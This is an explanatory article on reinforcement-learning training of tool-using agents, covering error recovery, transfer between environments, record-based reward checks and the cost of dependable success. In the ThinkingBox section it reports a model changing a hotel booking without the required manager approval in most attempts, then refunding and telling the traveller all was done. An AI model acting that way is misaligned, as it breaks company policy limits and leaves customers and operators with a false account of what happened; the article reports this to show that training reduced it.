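Real records are also harder to turn into training examples. An airline's live system has no verifier for each conversation and no snapshot to restore, and each customer makes her request once, so there is no successful run to compare with the failed one. A developer could instead rebuild the failed case in a test environment and run it many times.

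Corrections are also a biased sample of an agent's errors. Suppose an agent overcharges 50 customers for baggage and undercharges 50 others. If 40 of the first group complain and only 2 of the second do, about 95 percent of the corrections concern overcharging. An agent trained on them could learn to enter fewer paid bags, whatever the policy requires. Reviewing a random sample of conversations would give a more representative picture, but it takes extra work.

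Dong and colleagues used no data from real users, so their results do not show how much such training would reduce a deployed agent's failures. Their rules also come from a fixed set of environments and do not adapt when a service changes. They warn that updating the rules continuously might not solve this, because rules drawn from a few recent failures may apply only to those cases.

### When recovery fails or does harm

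A wrong value that looks normal, such as three bags instead of one, gives an agent no reason to start recovering. The agent can find the error only by checking another source, such as the customer or her receipt, but checking every value this way would slow down each task.

Agent-Reflex does show some progress with misleading content. Across seven categories of tool noise, it had a statistically clear lead over both EnvScaler and the untrained model in only two, misleading notes and incomplete information. Both kinds of noise leave a clue in the response, such as a note that does not fit the record or a missing field.

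Retrying can also cause harm. Suppose 5 percent of calls to a booking tool time out, and in 40 percent of those cases the airline has already made the booking. An agent that always repeats the call will create a duplicate booking for 2 percent of customers. An agent that first checks whether the booking exists avoids this. The right response depends on the type of error. Permission problems, missing records and invalid arguments made up about 39 percent of the tool errors in the survey behind Agent-Reflex, and repeating the same call fixes none of them.

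The Agent-Reflex rules record whether an action is reversible and whether a failed call might have had a partial effect, but Dong and colleagues list partial writes, where a failed call has already changed some data, among the faults that future training should cover. They also note that an agent that recovers from errors takes more actions than one that stops, so it can do more damage when it is wrong. For payments and cancellations, a developer may prefer an agent that stops and asks.

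A rule can also be right in one environment and wrong in another. One airline's booking tool might return the existing booking when a request is repeated, so retrying is safe, while another's might create a second booking each time. An agent that learned to retry at the first airline would charge customers twice at the second. This problem does not arise during reinforcement learning because Agent-Reflex looks up the rules for the agent's exact environment. In an unfamiliar system, the agent has no matching rules, so it has to check how the tool behaves before relying on a habit it learned in training.

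## Whether the gains carry over to new settings

A habit that an agent learned in training, such as retrying failed bookings, can do harm in a new system. A higher test score therefore reliably predicts better performance in a new system only if the test differs from training in the same ways that system does.

### Five distances of transfer

Transfer is the effect of training on performance in settings that the training did not include. Four recent studies cover settings that differ from the training environment to varying degrees. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained small models in one text environment at a time and tested them in four others. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment and also looked for ways to limit the damage to other skills. In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta,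 Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger model in one detailed simulated company and tested it on outside benchmarks. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) describes an agent that Microsoft trained with checks on the final state of a company's records.

| Distance | Example for a booking agent | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks | Another customer's request at the same airline | Xi and colleagues, Mehta and colleagues, Kundu and Milletari |
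| New perturbations | Wrong values from tools that only produced error messages in training | Dong and colleagues |
| New environments | Another company's customer service, with its own tools and records | Mehta and colleagues |
| New domains | Work of another kind, such as managing servers | Xi and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, Mehta and colleagues |
| Real deployment | Paying customers and live systems | None of these |

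How far a test suite is from an agent's training depends on the agent. τ²-Bench covers domains in which NoisyAgent trained, so NoisyAgent's gains there are short-distance transfer. But τ²-Bench is a new environment for the agent that Mehta and colleagues trained.

### Easy and hard tasks in the same environment

Xi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using GRPO and the AgentGym-RL framework. Two of their environments, the simulated store WebShop and the household tasks of ALFWorld, are common in this research. In the other three, the agent answers questions with a search engine (SearchQA), crafts items in a Minecraft-like game (TextCraft) or moves around a grid world (BabyAI).

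They split each environment's tasks into easy and hard by how often the untrained 7B model succeeded. The table shows that model's scores on the hard test tasks, in percent.

| Environment | No training | Trained on easy tasks | Trained on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
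| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |

Training on easy tasks produced between 64 and 94 percent of the improvement that training on hard tasks did. Much of what the agents learned was probably about the environment itself, such as which commands it accepts, which helps with every task. The share was smallest in SearchQA, where hard questions may require better searching as well as familiarity with the tool.

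Xi and colleagues also recommend training on easy tasks first, then hard ones. This order produced the highest overall score in five of the ten combinations of model and environment. In the other five, training on a random mixture, on easy tasks alone or on hard tasks alone did better, so the evidence for the recommendation is modest.

### New kinds of faults

NoisyAgent's tests mostly used the kinds of noise it had trained on. Agent-Reflex is a harder test of unfamiliar faults, because Dong and colleagues designed their training faults without reference to AgentNoiseBench. The faults they injected were all error messages.

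Under tool noise, the agent had a statistically clear lead only on misleading notes and incomplete information. It had none on explicit failures, which it had practised most directly, so practice on particular faults cannot fully explain its better scores. The test environments were also new, so the experiment does not show whether the agent got better at handling faults or at using tools in general.

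### New environments and interfaces

Transfer was much weaker when Xi and colleagues moved the trained agents to other environments. The table shows the 7B model's average scores over eight runs per task, with training environments in rows and test environments in columns.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
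| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

The agents gained 41.5 points on average in the environment where they trained and 3.4 points in the others. BabyAI accounts for more than 60 percent of the total gain in new environments. Excluding it as a test environment lowers the 3.4-point average to 1.7.

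Training in SearchQA produced the largest single gain, raising the WebShop score by 18.5 points. Both environments require searching. The untrained model tended to paste the whole instruction into the store's search box, whereas the agent trained in SearchQA searched for the important details. Training in WebShop raised the SearchQA score by only 2.1 points, so environments that share a skill do not necessarily prepare an agent equally well for each other.

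The largest loss was also in WebShop, where the BabyAI-trained agent's score fell from 28.6 to 10.3 percent. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and the researchers argue that the agent came to depend on the list. The 3B model's results do not fit this explanation, because its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4 percent after the same training. Its ALFWorld score fell from 13.2 to 4.5 percent. Training in BabyAI can evidently harm other skills, but the skills affected seem to vary by model.

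Most of the 7B agents had difficulty transferring to ALFWorld. ALFWorld responds to every invalid command with "Nothing happens", so an agent that uses the wrong format gets no hint about how to correct it. An agent would have the same problem with a company booking system that returned one generic error for every mistake.

The researchers also used GPT-5-mini to classify the agents' failures. In WebShop, agents trained there lost track of the state or their earlier findings in 4.3 percent of their failures, compared with 21.9 percent for agents trained elsewhere. Confirmation bias, where an agent sticks to its first idea without checking it, accounted for more than 10 percent of failures everywhere.

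### Forgetting after further training

Developers often keep training an agent as they add new systems, which could erase what it learned before. Xi and colleagues tested this in 20 experiments by training the 7B model in one environment and then in another. The agents largely kept their earlier skills. After training in WebShop and then TextCraft, for example, the model scored 86.3 percent in WebShop, compared with 86.5 percent before the TextCraft training. It scored 82.5 percent in TextCraft, slightly above the 80.9 percent from training in TextCraft alone.

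When agents were trained on longer sequences covering all five environments, the final results were close to those from training on a mixture. Forgetting was worse on ALFWorld and SearchQA than on the other three. Adding environments one after another may therefore be acceptable for developers who can't rerun all the old training, as long as they keep running the old tests.

The order of training environments matters more when the agent is tested in environments it has never trained in. Training in BabyAI and then SearchQA gave scores 15.6 points higher in TextCraft and 10.0 points higher in ALFWorld than the reverse order. The researchers attribute this to moving from detailed to sparse feedback. Adding BabyAI after TextCraft reduced the WebShop score from 38.3 to 23.0 percent, so an extra environment can also undo useful transfer.

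### Why a similar study found mostly losses

Liu and colleagues found that training in one environment usually lowered performance in others. They trained Llama-3.1-8B for 150 steps in one of four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) or SciWorld (a simulated laboratory). They ran each experiment with three random seeds and averaged the success rate over the last four saved versions of the model.

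The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so any losses there would have been hidden. The researchers therefore made two starting models. They trained the first with reinforcement learning in WebShop for 20 steps. They made the second by fine-tuning Llama on expert examples from SciWorld and on its own runs from WebShop and ALFWorld. The table shows the second model's success rates in percent.

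| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, all 12 scores outside the training environment fell, by about 4 points on average, while Xi and colleagues found an average gain of 3.4 points. The starting models explain part of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues had already trained theirs on some of the test environments, which means many of the losses are cases of forgetting. With the first starting model, training in ALFWorld cut the WebShop score from 34.4 to 15.2 percent, which is still far above the original Llama's near-zero score. Xi and colleagues' starting models had no such preparation, so the team could only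 measure changes to the models' existing abilities.

The two studies also used different model families, and Xi and colleagues' version of WebShop gives partial credit, so neither result is a general estimate of transfer. The difference that matters to a developer is whether the agent's skill in the other environment came from recent training, because further training may erase that skill.

### Environments that do less damage

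Liu and colleagues looked for features of the training environment that are associated with smaller losses. They measured the information in an environment by the average number of characters per observation, and planning complexity by the average number of steps per run, counting every failed run as 50 steps. The last column below averages the losses in the previous table.

| Trained in | Characters per observation | Steps per run | Average loss elsewhere (points) |
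|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 6.7 |

Training in SciWorld and Sokoban, which both have long observations and long runs, did the least damage to other skills. WebShop has short runs, and ALFWorld has short observations. The researchers conclude that information-rich states and complex planning help preserve other skills, and that realism matters less. The agent scored higher on SciWorld after training in Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, than after training in ALFWorld (13.0 versus 10.0 percent), even though ALFWorld and SciWorld involve similar actions.

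Four environments are too few to establish this pattern, and Liu and colleagues call the evidence indicative rather than conclusive. The planning measure also mostly reflects how often the starting model fails, because failed runs count as 50 steps. It ranks the four environments in the same order as their failure rates, so difficulty explains the results just as well as planning does.

Another possible explanation is that agents lose more in other environments when they gain more in their own. The ALFWorld agent gained 61 points in its own environment and the SciWorld agent only 20. To test this, the researchers trained the Sokoban agent for 300 steps, until its gain reached 68 points. Its average loss elsewhere rose from 3.7 to 4.7 points. That is about the same as the WebShop agent's loss and less than the ALFWorld agent's. The amount an agent learns therefore explains some of the difference,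 but probably not all.

### Adding irrelevant details

Observations are easier to change than the planning that a task requires. Liu and colleagues added short, irrelevant text to the observations in half of the training rollouts. For example, a kitchen description might mention that the wall is blue. The correct actions and the rewards stayed the same, as in domain randomization.

The added text raised 11 of 15 scores in untrained environments, lowered 3 and left 1 unchanged. The average gain was 2.8 points. The second starting model had its best result with training in WebShop, as its ALFWorld score rose from 17.0 to 25.8 percent. Performance in the training environments changed little, and the largest drop was 4 points.

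This is better evidence than the comparison of four environments because the researchers deliberately changed one feature. It mainly shows a way to reduce losses, since 14 of the 15 scores remained below the starting model's. The method may work because the observations are longer, as the researchers argue, or because the agent sees varied text that it has to ignore. Adding the same long passage to every observation would help distinguish between these explanations.

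The kind of irrelevant text could matter too. The researchers suggest, for example, putting a monitor that shows a random WebShop page in an ALFWorld room. An agent trained this way would already have seen WebShop pages before being tested on WebShop. A stricter test would take the irrelevant text from sources unrelated to the test environments.

### Warm-up training and reasoning

The two starting models also allow a comparison of reinforcement learning with and without a supervised warm-up. The warm-up included WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld but not Sokoban. Each cell gives the success rate before and after reinforcement learning.

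| Reinforcement learning in | Tested in | Without warm-up | With warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | WebShop | 34.4 → 15.0 | 38.3 → 34.0 |
| Sokoban | ALFWorld | 25.8 → 20.5 | 21.9 → 20.0 |
| ALFWorld | WebShop | 34.4 → 15.2 | 38.3 → 30.5 |
| WebShop | ALFWorld | 25.8 → 10.8 | 21.9 → 17.0 |
| ALFWorld | Sokoban | 12.5 → 14.0 | 14.1 → 9.8 |
| WebShop | Sokoban | 12.5 → 12.8 | 14.1 → 9.0 |

The warm-up protected skills in the environments it covered. The warm-up examples from WebShop and ALFWorld were the model's own runs, including failures, so even imperfect practice seems to help. In Sokoban, which the warm-up did not cover, the model with the warm-up lost 4 to 5 points, while the model without it gained slightly. A company could use a warm-up to protect an agent's skills on known systems, but the agent may get worse on unknown ones. The evidence for this risk comes from only one environment,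 where success rates were low to begin with.

In another test, the agents acted without writing out their reasoning, both during and after training. This lowered 13 of the 17 reported scores in environments where the agents had not trained. With the first starting model, the agent trained in ALFWorld improved from 73 to 77 percent there, but its WebShop score fell from 15.2 to 0.8 percent. A developer who tested only in ALFWorld would have chosen the version without written reasoning, which hardly works in WebShop.

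Liu and colleagues suggest that agents without explicit reasoning learn narrow shortcuts. These agents also could not reason during the tests, which made the test environments harder for them. To find out whether training caused their lower scores, the researchers could measure how much the starting model's scores fall when its reasoning is turned off.

### Losses on untrained benchmarks

A robustness method can also weaken skills that its own tests do not cover. NoisyAgent, which trains agents with faulty tools and unclear requests, reported gains on τ²-Bench and VitaBench. Dong and colleagues reproduced the method with Qwen3-8B and tested the trained model on more benchmarks. The table also includes Qwen3-8B trained with Simia, a method from Li and colleagues that uses a language model to simulate the tools.

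| Test suite | Untrained | NoisyAgent, reproduced | Simia |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 26.2 | 42.8 | 31.8 |
| VitaBench | 11.4 | 15.3 | 1.8 |
| BFCL V4 | 40.4 | 35.6 | 23.9 |
| ACEBench | 54.0 | 52.0 | 32.0 |
| ToolSandbox | 69.1 | 71.5 | 61.7 |

NoisyAgent's score fell in all six categories of BFCL V4, the fourth version of the function-calling benchmark. The largest drop, from 90.2 to 65.4 percent, accounts for about half of the fall in the overall score. That category mostly tests whether the model writes function calls correctly, a basic skill that noise in training should not make less useful.

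These numbers should be treated with caution because a competing team ran the comparison. NoisyAgent's developers had not released their trained model, so Dong and colleagues rebuilt it from the paper. A mistake in the rebuilt model, or a mismatch with the format of one category, could produce a large drop. The rebuilt model barely declined in the other main category of ordinary function calls, from 80.9 to 79.9 percent, which is one sign of such a problem. Tests of the original model would show whether the method or the reproduction caused the loss.

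Training does not always involve this trade-off, since EnvScaler and Agent-Reflex improved on all five suites in the same comparison. Developers can still miss a loss if they report only the suites closest to their training data. Running a fixed set of unrelated tests before and after training would help catch it.

### The case for realism

The strongest result on transfer to very different settings comes from Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI, who built a simulated retailer of computer parts called Corecraft. It has 23 tools and more than 2,500 linked records, such as orders, warranties and compatibility rules. The records contain gaps and conflicting timestamps, and the search tools cut off long lists without warning. In one test, GPT-5.2 searched for all the November orders of a product, received the maximum of ten results and treated the list as complete.

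The team trained GLM 4.6, a 357-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 tasks. Experts wrote a list of requirements for each task, and a language model checked the agent's final response against them. The reward in training was the share of requirements the response met, but a response had to meet all of them to pass in testing. Going through the training tasks once raised the agent's pass rate on 150 new Corecraft tasks from 25.4 to 36.8 percent.

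| Outside test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL, simple calls | 91.5 | 93.5 |
| BFCL, parallel calls | 91.0 | 95.5 |
| τ²-Bench, retail | 68.7 | 76.1 |
| Toolathlon, average success | 18.8 | 25.6 |
| Toolathlon, pass@3 | 29.6 | 35.2 |
| Toolathlon, pass^3 | 9.3 | 17.6 |

The retail tasks in τ²-Bench are close to Corecraft's customer service tasks. Toolathlon is less similar, with 108 tasks that use 604 tools and include grading coursework and managing servers. The gain on Toolathlon was 6.8 points, about 60 percent of the gain on new Corecraft tasks. In the experiments by Xi and colleagues, the gain in new environments was only about 8 percent of the gain in the training environment. The comparison is rough because the models and tests differ so much, but it shows that the weak transfer of small models in text games is not a general limit.

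Toolathlon's pass^3 is also rare evidence that consistency can carry over. The agent solved 10 tasks on all three runs before training and 19 afterwards. Among tasks it solved at least once, the share it solved every time rose from 31 to 50 percent. The net gain of nine tasks is statistically significant by McNemar's test if the trained agent still solved at least four of the original ten on all three runs. Mehta and colleagues do not report how many of the ten it still solved.

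The Corecraft researchers attribute the transfer to the environment's quality, diversity and realism. Liu and colleagues found that realism did not explain which environments preserved other skills, but the two results are compatible. Corecraft's detailed records and long tasks fit Liu and colleagues' idea that rich information and planning matter. The two groups also mean different things by realism. ALFWorld resembles a household but has little in common with shopping online, whereas Corecraft resembles the office work in the outside tests.

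Neither study isolates the effect of realism. Mehta and colleagues left it to future work to train the same model in a simplified Corecraft and compare the results. Gains from artificial environments can also carry over to new settings, as EnvScaler's results on τ-bench show. A similar amount of any practice with tools might therefore have helped GLM 4.6. An independent comparison would be all the more valuable because Surge AI built the environment whose quality the paper credits. For now, a developer has good reason to train an agent on work that resembles the agent's future job, but less reason to pay for realism itself.

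### Training on the final records

Corecraft's reward depends on the agent's final response, which can be wrong about what the agent did. ThinkingBox, a test system from Microsoft, checks the records instead. Each task has several checks $c_i$, and the result is their product:

$$V = \prod_{i=1}^{m} c_i, \qquad c_i \in \{0, 1\}$$

If any check fails, the result is 0. The checks cover both required changes and unwanted ones, such as a refund to the wrong customer. They accept any sequence of actions that leaves the right records. In 30 of the 507 benchmark tasks, they also cover the final message.

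Kundu and Milletari describe a traveller who wants to move from a suite to a cheaper room. Company policy requires a manager's approval, but the open model Qwen3.8-27B made the change without it in 15 of 20 attempts. It then refunded the money and told the traveller everything was done. After 50 steps of reinforcement learning on tasks outside the benchmark, the model did not change the booking or payments in any of the 20 attempts.

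Across the benchmark, the number of tasks that the model passed on all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107. An agent that had only learned to refuse requests would be unlikely to achieve this, because the tasks typically require several actions. Chance in the test runs doesn't plausibly explain the rise either. Even if none of the original 38 tasks were among the 107, McNemar's statistic would be about 33, far above the significance threshold of 3.84.

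The starting score is less certain, because *One Success Isn't Reliability*, the paper on the same benchmark, gives Qwen3.8-27B a pass^20 of 10.93 percent, or about 55 tasks, while the post gives 38. The two evaluations may have used different settings. The difference of 17 tasks is much smaller than the gain of 69, so the improvement is probably real. How well it transfers to new settings depends on how closely the training tasks resemble the benchmark. If the training tasks came from the same simulated companies, the result would show transfer to new tasks but not to new environments.

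### What repeated success costs

Kundu and Milletari conclude that the cheapest way to get one successful attempt is not the cheapest way to get a task done dependably. In their results, Claude Opus 5 succeeds on 66.50 percent of single runs and has a pass^20 of 47.53 percent, while Qwen3.8-27B succeeds on 51.70 percent of single runs but has a pass^20 of only 10.93 percent.

At hypothetical prices of 1 cent per run with Qwen and 3 cents with Claude, the average cost per successful run is 1.9 cents for Qwen and 4.5 cents for Claude. A company that wants to automate only dependable tasks might run every task 20 times and keep those that always succeed. It would then spend $1.83 per task kept with Qwen and $1.26 with Claude.

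With these success rates, Qwen is cheaper per successful run if a Claude run costs more than about 1.3 times as much as a Qwen run, but it is cheaper per dependable task only if a Claude run costs more than about 4.3 times as much. Training that raises pass^20 can therefore save money even if it makes each run somewhat longer. Corecraft training, for example, raised the average number of turns on Toolathlon from 27.9 to 33.2.

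### From simulated users to real ones

Simulated users make it harder to predict how an agent will perform in deployment. In ThinkingBox, the simulated user is cooperative, never changes her goal, and provides further facts when the agent asks. Her opening request and the initial state of the records are the same on every run. A high pass^20 therefore shows that an agent is consistent under these conditions, but a real customer might misremember her booking number or leave halfway through.

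Training and testing can also use the same model to simulate the user. Dong and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to write user corrections for Agent-Reflex, following the usual set-up of τ²-Bench, where GPT-4.1 often plays the customer. If it also played the customer in their tests, some of the improvement on τ²-Bench could come from familiarity with GPT-4.1's writing style. Testing with a different model as the user, or with a small number of human conversations, would reveal this.

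A company can measure average success in deployment by reviewing a random sample of finished cases. To measure pass^k, it would have to rebuild some of those cases in a test environment and run each one many times. Keeping the original faults and incomplete records in some of the rebuilt cases would test robustness to the company's own conditions.
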